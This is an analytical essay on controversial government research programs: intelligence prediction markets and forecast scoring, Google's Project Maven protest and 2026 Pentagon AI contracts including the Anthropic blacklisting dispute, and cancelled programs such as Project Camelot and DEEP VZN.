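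Later platforms mostly used polls. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the winning team, runs a public forecasting site. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran another, Foretell, which later became INFER. Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, was for insiders. Civil servants, intelligence officers, diplomats and academics forecast there anonymously, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*.

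### Why the new programs caused no scandal

The successors differed from the cancelled market in several ways at once.

| | Policy Analysis Market | Internal market | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DARPA | IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office | IARPA |
| Forecasters | Eventually the public | Officials with access to classified systems | Mostly members of the public |
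| Reward for accuracy | Small cash winnings | Points | A place in the rankings |

The questions became duller in SciCast, but the internal market still covered grim subjects. A typical question there might be whether fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people in a week. Samotin and her co-authors use a contract on a North Korean nuclear test to illustrate how the market worked. That contract is similar to the question about a North Korean missile attack that Senators Wyden and Dorgan denounced in 2003. So a grim subject was not enough to cause a scandal when the public couldn't see the market and nobody could win money.

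This suggests, but doesn't prove, that removing the cash saved these programs. Any of three other changes might have been enough: John Poindexter had left the government, Congress was no longer fighting over his office's budget, and no senator was looking for embarrassing material on IARPA's websites.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall this year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it falls and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers.

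Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

When researchers say that one method was 30% more accurate than another, they usually mean that its Brier score was 30% lower. A fall from 0.20 to 0.14 is a real improvement, but smaller than many readers would guess. It is roughly the difference between giving a 55% chance and a 63% chance to events that then happen.

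### What the tournament found

The Good Judgment Project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It beat other university teams by 30% to 70%, according to figures from the project's leaders in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit four methods for their forecasters' accuracy. They trained people to avoid common errors of judgement and to start from base rates, and they used teams and markets to encourage careful thinking. They also put the best forecasters, roughly the top 2% each year, into elite teams of "superforecasters", and improved the formulas for combining many forecasts into one.

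Markets did well, but they were not clearly the best method. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts of 261 events by more than 2,400 people randomly assigned to markets or polls. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls can be more accurate than markets when researchers give more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and move the average closer to 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense because each person may know something different. If five people with separate evidence all say 70%, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so their skill does not explain the polls' advantage.

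*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with the stated beliefs of the same traders. The combined beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices, and using both was more accurate than using prices alone.

These results weaken the case for reviving the 2003 market in its original form, because the government could have gained much of the accuracy by asking people questions and scoring their answers. But the comparison is a little unfair to Hanson's design, because traders in the 2017 experiment needed another trader to take the other side, while his software would trade with anyone. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the two arrangements on 147 questions with more than 1,300 forecasters. Hanson's type was more accurate, most clearly when few people were trading, and the Policy Analysis Market would have had many questions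 with few traders.

### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013, David Ignatius of *The Washington Post* reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret information. Versions of this claim have circulated since. For example, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), a paper for Good Judgment, repeated it with a figure of over 30%.

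The best evidence supports a narrower claim. IARPA's program manager, Seth Goldstein, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the agencies' internal market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But that method combined polls of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, so the comparison did not test superforecasters alone. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, acknowledge this and admit that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his article, so his figure may have come from other data.

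The comparison also set the project's poll against the agencies' market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities [pseudonym] and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, found that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the agencies' market. A simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method afterwards from about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from how the project combined its forecasts, a method the agencies could have copied.

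Still, when both groups used markets, outsiders without secret information matched officials who had it. That is good evidence against the complaint that a public market would only collect amateurs' guesses, at least for ordinary political questions, but it is weak evidence about forecasting terrorist plots. It also doesn't show that outsiders know more than specialists, because the officials chose which questions to answer and may have forecast outside their specialties.

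The internal market's apparent advantage over traditional intelligence reports is also doubtful. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked five experienced analysts to turn the reports' wording into percentages. Those percentages were off by 42 points on average, and the market's by 30. But the analysts had first given their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. Analysts whose own forecasts were worse also gave less accurate percentages for the reports, so the reports may have scored badly partly because of how the analysts interpreted them.

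For a better comparison, the agencies would need to score their own work. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* criticizes them for not doing this systematically.

### Hardly anyone used the forecasts

One official estimated that analysts cited the internal market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports while it ran, about one or two a year. None of the 25 national security professionals Samotin and her colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into a finished report.

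The interviews suggest three main reasons. Sixty percent of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts' fear that a record of numerical forecasts would expose their mistakes. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities. One interviewee argued that few important foreign policy choices depend on whether an event has a 20% or a 40% chance of happening. Forty-eight percent said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. An analyst who never used the market had assumed it was for "people who were bored". Only 8% said the platforms were hard to use, and another 8% blamed a lack of transparency.

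The sample was small and included only people who already knew about these programs, but the market's history supports what they said. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a finished product was outside its job as a research agency. Funding ran out in 2020 without any public outcry.

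The Policy Analysis Market would probably have had the same trouble, because its forecasts would have come from outsiders, whom analysts had even less reason to trust. Many interviewees thought that a senior official could have changed analysts' habits by asking for the forecasts, but after July 2003 few officials would have wanted to ask. The market's main advantage was that journalists and scholars could have read its prices even if the government ignored them.

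### What was delayed and what nobody tried

The delay was about seven years for a prediction market used by intelligence officials and nine for Hanson's combination bets. These figures are upper limits on the harm the uproar did, because Congress would probably have closed Poindexter's office that autumn anyway, and universities and companies kept studying prediction markets in the meantime. An earlier start also might not have helped, since some of the most useful discoveries came from polls and training, which the Pentagon's project was not designed to study.

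The government never tried a large public market on the effects of its own policies, such as a withdrawal of troops from Saudi Arabia. DAGGRE had the necessary software, but it was a small market on foreign events.

It's hard to say how much such forecasts would have helped. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that markets on conditional questions cannot easily separate correlation from causation. Suppose Saudi Arabia is equally likely to be calm or tense next year, and unrest breaks out in 10% of calm years and 50% of tense ones, whether or not American troops are there. If the US withdraws them in 80% of calm years but only 20% of tense ones, a perfectly accurate market will show an 18% chance of unrest with a withdrawal and 42% without one. A president might wrongly conclude that withdrawing the troops prevents unrest.

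### Forecasting in 2026

The internal market, the tournament, DAGGRE and SciCast have all ended. The government experiments that Asterisk describes in *Are prediction markets good for anything?*, including those at the CIA and in British intelligence, were small. Commercial exchanges now handle far more trading than any of them did.

Software can also do much of what the tournament's best volunteers did. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting. *The copier line*, a later analysis of the same test, found that the leading AI systems were closer to matching superforecasters than to clearly beating them. It also found that, of 527 entrants that could see a market's price before forecasting, 442 were less accurate than the price and none was demonstrably more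 accurate.

An intelligence agency could therefore get a good estimate for many political questions today without recruiting thousands of volunteers. But it would still have to persuade analysts and policymakers to use the estimate, which the people running the internal market failed to do in ten years.

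## What did the Google protest against Project Maven stop?

An employee protest made Google leave Project Maven in 2018, but the project continued and has become one of the American military's main systems for finding and striking targets. The protest also led Google to publish limits on its military work, which it kept until 2025. Senators had led the attacks on the Pentagon's programs in 2003, while the anger over Maven came mainly from Google's employees, who could end only their own company's part.

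### What Google supplied

The Defense Department wanted Maven's software to help its overstretched analysts interpret images from its 1,100 drones, so that it could direct bombing strikes against the Islamic State more accurately.

Google won the Project Maven work in September 2017 over competitors including IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. Kate Conger, a Gizmodo reporter, told PBS News Hour that Google's software would label cars, buildings and people. The software was meant to save analysts time, not to choose targets for them.

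Google tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept. Executives told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, while Conger put it at about $15 million. Either sum was small for Google, but its executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Conger, who had obtained some of the executives' emails, said they discussed the likely public reaction much more than whether the work was right.

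### From disclosure to withdrawal

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end it (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics had signed their own letter by the start of June, and the number later passed 1,000.

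The Intercept published the $250 million figure on 31 May. The next morning Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. Employees had asked Google to cancel it, but the company would still finish its 18-month term, which ran until March 2019.

On 7 June Pichai published principles for Google's AI work. Google promised not to pursue technologies that were "likely to cause overall harm" or that would "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also said it would keep working with governments and militaries in other ways. The word "directly" left unclear whether Google could still build software that labels a truck in a drone video, which doesn't injure anyone itself but may help someone decide to bomb the truck. Castelino thought it unclear whether the principles would prevent another project like Maven.

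### The arguments for leaving and for staying

In their letter, the employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and that the contract endangered the company's reputation and contradicted its values. Some signers opposed any work for the military, while others worried about this use of AI in particular because they expected that computers would eventually decide whether to carry out a strike. Critics outside Google added that the government was secretive about its drone strikes and that there was evidence the strikes had killed more civilians than it reported.

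On the other side, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, compared the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If that was right, the best AI companies would put the country at risk by refusing to help. The board had some interest in the matter, since one of its members was Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company.

A more practical argument for Maven was that analysts badly needed the help. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people had been spending 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 support this argument, as an Army corps using Maven's software needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

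But these figures measure speed and labour, and don't show whether the strikes hit the right people, which mattered most to many of the critics. CSIS says the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it gives no error rates or casualty figures. If better labelling meant fewer mistaken strikes, conscientious engineers would have had a strong reason to stay, but neither side had good public evidence on whether it did in 2018.

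### What carried on

Google began handing Maven over while it was still working on the project. Early in 2019 The Intercept obtained an email to staff from Kent Walker, a senior vice president. He wrote that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computers, though not with Google's AI services. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new company. Walker did not name it, so it is unclear whether he meant Palantir, which soon became the project's main contractor.

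Maven now does far more than label video. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. AI models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live images. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

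The employees who feared that their labels would feed into targeting were therefore right. They also feared that a computer would decide whether to strike. That has not happened, according to the Pentagon and Palantir, who say that people still check the labels and give the order. But when a small team handles hundreds of targets a day, each person may have little time to check the labels.

The project has also grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract*, 2025). If the Pentagon spends all of it, Palantir will receive about $255 million a year, almost exactly what Google's executives had hoped for. Maven had just over 20,000 users when the Pentagon raised the limit, and about five times as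 many in September 2026.

In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", one with a permanent place in the defense budget. By then every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO has its own version. In October the Marine Corps gave access to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

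Maven's heaviest known use was in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. Officials told Terrill the figure was more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven helped strike 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley's office manages the system, so he has a reason to give it credit, and no one has published an estimate of how many targets the military would have struck without it.

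Project Maven's earlier history is harder to document. The website 3DTested, a much weaker source, mentions the 2021 Kabul airlift and the supply of target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022.

### What the protest changed

The protest's clearest effect was to change who did the work. It probably didn't slow the work much, because Google gave nine months' notice and helped the Pentagon with the handover, but there is no public measure of any delay.

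Google's policy change lasted more than six years, but its promises ruled out only some military work. Walker's 2019 email listed cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care as areas where Google might still work for the armed forces. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract did not allow either company to deny the service to a particular part of that government. Google says Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military work, but leaked training materials showed that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects, which are similar to those it had built for Maven.

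The protest's effect on oversight is the most uncertain. Through the protest, the public learned of a contract that Google had hidden. But after Google left, the engineers most willing to object no longer worked on Maven, so they could not refuse to build a new feature or tell reporters about it. DefenseScoop reported that the three Pentagon organisations that shared Maven from 2022 said little about it, although CSIS found the government and its contractors much more open by 2026. If Google had stayed, it might have insisted on better safeguards, or it might have kept quiet to protect $250 million a year.

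### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Maven was also central to the next big dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Palantir used Claude in Maven to let analysts question the system in ordinary English and get suggested courses of action. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract.

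The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026, when they renegotiated their agreement. The Pentagon wanted to be allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove terms it had previously accepted, which barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from the products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months.

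Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

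The company lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law to deal with sabotage and spying, mainly by hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

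The majority had some basis for worrying about dependence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI supplier for its classified work and could not easily switch. That reliance is a good reason to find more suppliers, which the Pentagon has now done. The judges disagree about whether it is also a reason to declare an American company a security risk.

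On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, noted on 20 November that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and thought it would probably agree to the rehearing. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In June a presidential memo had also required AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, weakening or changing a model that troops depend on.

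### Google's agreement of 2026

Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025. In late April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

Google's agreement with the Pentagon says that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, nothing in the agreement obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that if Google's safety settings prevented the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove them.

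"Lawful" also permits more than it may seem to. An agency can legally buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. The ACLU complained about this gap in privacy law in 2003, when it opposed Total Information Awareness.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal as news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

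Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He wrote a detailed set of limits for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, he says senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that nobody evaluated his proposal.

Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the announcement and resigned in October. She told Biddle that she objected to Google's work for both the American and Israeli militaries (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). After she spoke out, Google told its British staff that it would not enforce a clause forbidding former employees to criticise the company, but it did not change the contract.

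| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Software to label objects in drone video | General-purpose AI models for classified networks |
| Employees who signed | About 4,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Position of rivals | Three had competed for the work | Several had agreed to similar terms |
| Google's response | Let the contract lapse and published limits | Kept the agreement and defended it |

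### Why the second protest had less effect

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven (not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), blames layoffs. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a letter, and a company that hopes to replace engineers with AI has less reason to worry if some of them quit. This is believable, but the only evidence for it is the opinion of people who know the company. Timing may also partly explain the smaller number of signatures, since the count of 1,000 comes from only about a week after the agreement.

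She also said that after 2018 Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. More direct evidence comes from the DeepMind researcher, who said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter and many did not know about the deal. Liguori told Breese that Google had deleted links she posted to articles about Nimbus if they contained the word "genocide". Closed forums can explain why fewer people protested, but not why executives were willing to ignore 1,000 employees, including some who built the company's most important product.

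Unlike in 2018, Google would have been almost alone in refusing in 2026, and Anthropic was the example of what might happen if it did. The behaviour of competitors explains less. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say that its refusal would not keep AI out of classified networks. But that was nearly as true in 2018, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all wanted the Maven contract, and Google withdrew anyway.

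Anthropic's blacklisting, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars, probably mattered a great deal. When Google left Maven, it gave up a small contract and the hope of larger ones, and the Pentagon cooperated in an orderly handover. In 2026, an executive who sympathised with the protesters would have had to weigh the risk of a penalty like Anthropic's, and Google could tell its staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

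The best explanation is that Google's leaders wanted military business again, while the threat of punishment made it harder for them to change their minds. Layoffs and closed forums then weakened the people who might have persuaded them. Fear of the Pentagon can't be the whole explanation, because Google dropped its pledge a year before anyone blacklisted Anthropic, so its executives had apparently already decided that they wanted this kind of work. The threat also didn't force Google to accept every term it did. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI that, as far as the public can see, contains a firmer guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance.

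The type of product may have mattered too. In 2018 employees could object to a specific piece of software with an obvious use. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so an engineer who improves it for hospitals or power companies also improves it for the Pentagon. The DeepMind researcher complained that colleagues could not see or check what the military would do with it. Protests are harder to organise against a use that only people on a classified network can observe.

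Public anger had more effect on OpenAI than on Google. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon set off a customer boycott of ChatGPT and dissent among its staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI kept the contract.

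## What do other cancelled and surviving programs show?

Public anger ended the Policy Analysis Market in a day, while Project Maven lost a contractor and kept growing. Other cases from 1958 to 2023 suggest that programs are easiest to cancel when they have barely started, and that related work nearly always continues elsewhere, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Other common explanations for cancellation, such as secrecy or an unpopular leader, have clear exceptions.

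### The 1958 ban on studying surrender

On 8 August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington put into the Congressional Record a newspaper article by Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general who wrote for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*. Phillips reported that research organisations working for the Pentagon were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack, and that one of them was studying when it would be best to surrender. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) explains that Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences and cared little about the study.

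Senator Richard Russell of Georgia responded to the study by proposing to amend a spending bill to bar the government from paying anyone to study "when and how or in what circumstances" the country should surrender, or from paying the salary of any official who commissioned such a study. On 15 August, a week after Symington introduced the article, the Senate adopted the amendment by 88 votes to 2. The bill became law on 27 August, according to the US Code's *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations* (2016).

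Most senators thought the study was *Strategic Surrender*, a book by Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research organisation. The book was mainly a history of how wars had ended, with some speculation about nuclear weapons. The Defense Department said the book's main purpose was to understand what might make an enemy surrender. In a review that autumn, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, a reviewer for Air & Space Forces Magazine thought it logical for an organisation that studies war to study how the fighting stops.

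Sources disagree about whether anyone was studying an American surrender. *American Diplomacy* says nobody was. But Phillips, in *More About Strategic Surrender*, insisted that readers had blamed the wrong study. The director of a research organisation he didn't name had told him about another one, and doubted that the country could keep fighting after an attack that killed 40 million people. Phillips had his own reporting to defend, but an Associated Press story from the time supports him. It quoted a senator who said a Pentagon official had described a broad study of all-out war, part of which covered the conditions that might force either side to surrender. So there probably was a theoretical study of surrender, though nobody has shown that the government was planning to give up.

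The senators mostly objected to the subject and said little about the quality of the research. Russell wanted to assure Americans that their government would not consider surrender even as a theoretical exercise. Styles Bridges wanted the government to fire any employee who had taken part. Richard Neuberger asked whether the Senate would also legislate, without a hearing, if a newspaper reported that the President planned to paint the White House green. But a vote against the amendment would have looked like a vote for surrender, and some senators who disliked the amendment voted for it anyway. Frank Lausche said he wished nobody had offered it, but thought withdrawing it would do more harm than good.

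Time called the fight the "year's silliest issue", but the ban is still law and appears in PolicyRisk's *Study or Plan of Surrender; Use of Appropriations*, a copy of the statute last updated in April 2026. It didn't stop Kecskemeti's book, which was already finished. American Diplomacy considers the ban inconsequential, but this is hard to check because researchers put off by the law would have left no record of the studies they never proposed. Such studies could have been valuable because, as Phillips pointed out, a losing country has to consider stopping the fighting before the destruction leaves it with nothing to bargain with.

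### Project Camelot

Project Camelot had nearly the same aim as the Policy Analysis Market, which was to forecast political instability abroad. The Special Operations Research Office, which American University ran with Army money, planned it in 1964. Rohde (2007), in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, puts its budget at $4 million to $6 million over three to four years. The researchers planned to work in stages:

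1. Use existing research to build a model of the conditions that lead to revolutions and civil wars.
2. Test the model against 21 conflicts since 1940.
3. Study five countries that seemed likely to have revolutions. The list in February 1965 was Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela.
4. Test the model's predictions in one last country.

The model relied on the political scientist Harry Eckstein's distinction between the preconditions of a revolution (its underlying causes) and its precipitants (the events that set it off). Rohde applies the same distinction to the end of Camelot.

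The collapse began when Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, lied to Chilean scholars about Camelot. He visited Chile in spring 1965 to find out whether the project could do research there, and he falsely told the scholars that the National Science Foundation was paying for it and that two famous American sociologists were taking part. Johan Galtung, a Scandinavian sociologist working in Chile, had recently declined an invitation to join Camelot. He had a document that named the Army as the project's sponsor, and he told the Chileans.

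Newspapers on the left and the right denounced a "Pentagon plot", and a committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation. On 14 June the American ambassador, whom nobody had told about Nutini's work, sent an angry cable to Washington. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, cancelled Camelot on 8 July, hours before a congressional hearing on the affair and before the main research had begun.

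Camelot had never been secret. The research office had sent scholars a description of it in December 1964, which *Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints. Nutini's lie made an open project look like spying. Telling the truth might not have been enough, however, because Galtung objected to the Army's sponsorship itself. He rejected what he saw as the project's assumption that the American Army was a force for progress. Several of the researchers, by contrast, hoped their work would give the government peaceful alternatives to military force.

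Another underlying cause was a struggle between the State Department and the Pentagon over who should control research abroad. There were good reasons to doubt the science, but those doubts seem to have mattered less. Camelot was only meant to find out whether a predictive model was possible, and in a newspaper column, *Camelot Equaled 'Costalot'*, Chamberlain (1965) doubted that it would have revealed anything new.

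In August the Senate cut $1.1 million from the military budget because of the cancellation, according to UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds*. The research office survived, but more of its work became classified and the State Department gained a say in it. According to Rohde, private companies with few ties to universities eventually took up this kind of research. Public anger therefore helped move military social science from a fairly open setting into less open ones, as it later did with data mining.

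The Army hired anthropologists again in 2007, this time to advise commanders about the people living where their troops were deployed. The American Anthropological Association condemned the work as an "unacceptable application of anthropological expertise", but the program lasted until 2014, according to American University's *Letter in Protest of SORO*.

### DEEP VZN

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN in October 2021 to search for unknown animal viruses that might infect people. Washington State University led the five-year, $125 million program, which planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. An earlier USAID program, PREDICT, identified 1,173 viruses between 2009 and 2020, of which 958 were new to science. Those figures come from *Virus Field Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates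 programs for Congress.

Critics of DEEP VZN wanted to prevent pandemics as much as its supporters did, but thought this was a dangerous way to do it. Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, made a strong technical argument against it in his testimony to Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021). He argued that a virus known to be capable of causing a pandemic is a weapon, and that thousands of people have the skills to make one once scientists have identified it. He asked Congress whether preventing every natural pandemic, which he took to start about once every 20 years, would be worth giving thousands of people the power to release dozens of pandemic viruses at once.

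He also doubted the benefits. Moderna had designed its COVID-19 vaccine in under two days, so knowing about a virus in advance would save little time. And scientists had already spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat.

The argument has some gaps. Esvelt estimated how many people could make such a virus, but the risk also depends on how many would want to. The lack of discoveries suggests a low risk as well as a low benefit, because a search that seldom finds a dangerous virus seldom gives anyone a weapon. Still, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it could outweigh the benefits.

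GAO found that field research had helped doctors and scientists respond to outbreaks. A 2016 paper based partly on such research had warned that SARS-like viruses could cause another outbreak. In Bangladesh, researchers designed bamboo screens that keep bats, and the Nipah virus they carry, away from the palm sap people collect to eat. But the experts GAO consulted said that nobody had shown, or could show, that field research had prevented a pandemic.

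The program's leaders defended it in The Spokesman-Review's *Under pressure from Risch and others, Biden administration terminates WSU-led virus research*. Tom Kawula, one of the lead researchers, said that most samples would have come from dung and other sources that did not require catching animals, and that much of the project was meant to help scientists abroad do such work more safely. He thought people had confused the program with PREDICT, which had supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and in which his university had no part.

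DEEP VZN ended slowly and with little public uproar. Senators Jim Risch and Lindsey Graham questioned it in a letter to USAID in November 2021. In December two White House biosecurity officials privately advised the agency's head, Samantha Power, to shut it down, according to the BMJ Group. She ordered a review instead. USAID decided in June 2023 to stop funding this kind of work, and the public learned of the decision only when *The BMJ* reported it in September. By then the researchers had spent about $7.6 million and collected no samples.

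"Outrage" is probably not the right word for this. The senators applied political pressure, but they gave reasons, asked the agency for contrary evidence and thanked it for its replies. The review took long enough for officials to weigh the risks.

Other federal agencies continued to study wildlife viruses, and Washington State remained one of ten government-funded centres for research on emerging diseases. According to SafetyNews, one centre in that network later received a stop-work order stating that the network's research "has been deemed unsafe for Americans", without explaining the risks.

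### The Disinformation Governance Board

According to Wikipedia's *Disinformation Governance Board*, the Department of Homeland Security formed the board on 2 March 2022. It was supposed to advise the department's agencies on dealing with false information that threatened national security, such as the stories smugglers tell to persuade migrants to make the journey. The public learned of the board that spring. Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board* reports that critics, including conservatives, civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials, said the board's mission was unclear and that it could stifle free speech online.

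Critics also attacked Nina Jankowicz, the researcher the department had chosen to run the board. The department suspended the board in May, after what CNN (2022) described as weeks of attacks.

People still disagree about what the board would have done. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, told the Senate that it was a working group that would write guidelines to protect civil liberties. Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* (2022) also says the board was meant to provide "guardrails" for work the department had been doing for years. But in a letter to Mayorkas, Senators Grassley and Hawley (2022) wrote that whistleblower documents showed it was meant to do much more. If Mayorkas was right, the critics ended a check on work they distrusted, but they had good reason not to accept the department's assurances if the senators were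 right.

Mayorkas asked two former officials, one from a Republican administration and one from a Democratic one, to review the board. According to the Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*, they concluded that the department did not need the board but must still be able to deal with disinformation. Mayorkas ended the board on 24 August, the day an advisory council accepted their advice, but the department said in a statement quoted by HSToday (2022) that it would continue to address threats from disinformation.

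### Herman Kahn and James Newman

Herman Kahn's subject, nuclear war, was more shocking than that of any of these programs, but he kept writing. Kahn, a physicist by training who worked at RAND, published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. He thought it was reckless to threaten the Soviet Union with total destruction in response to any serious attack, and wanted the government to have more limited options. He also argued that a country could survive a nuclear war if it prepared. One of his tables, "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", listed outcomes with two million or more deaths.

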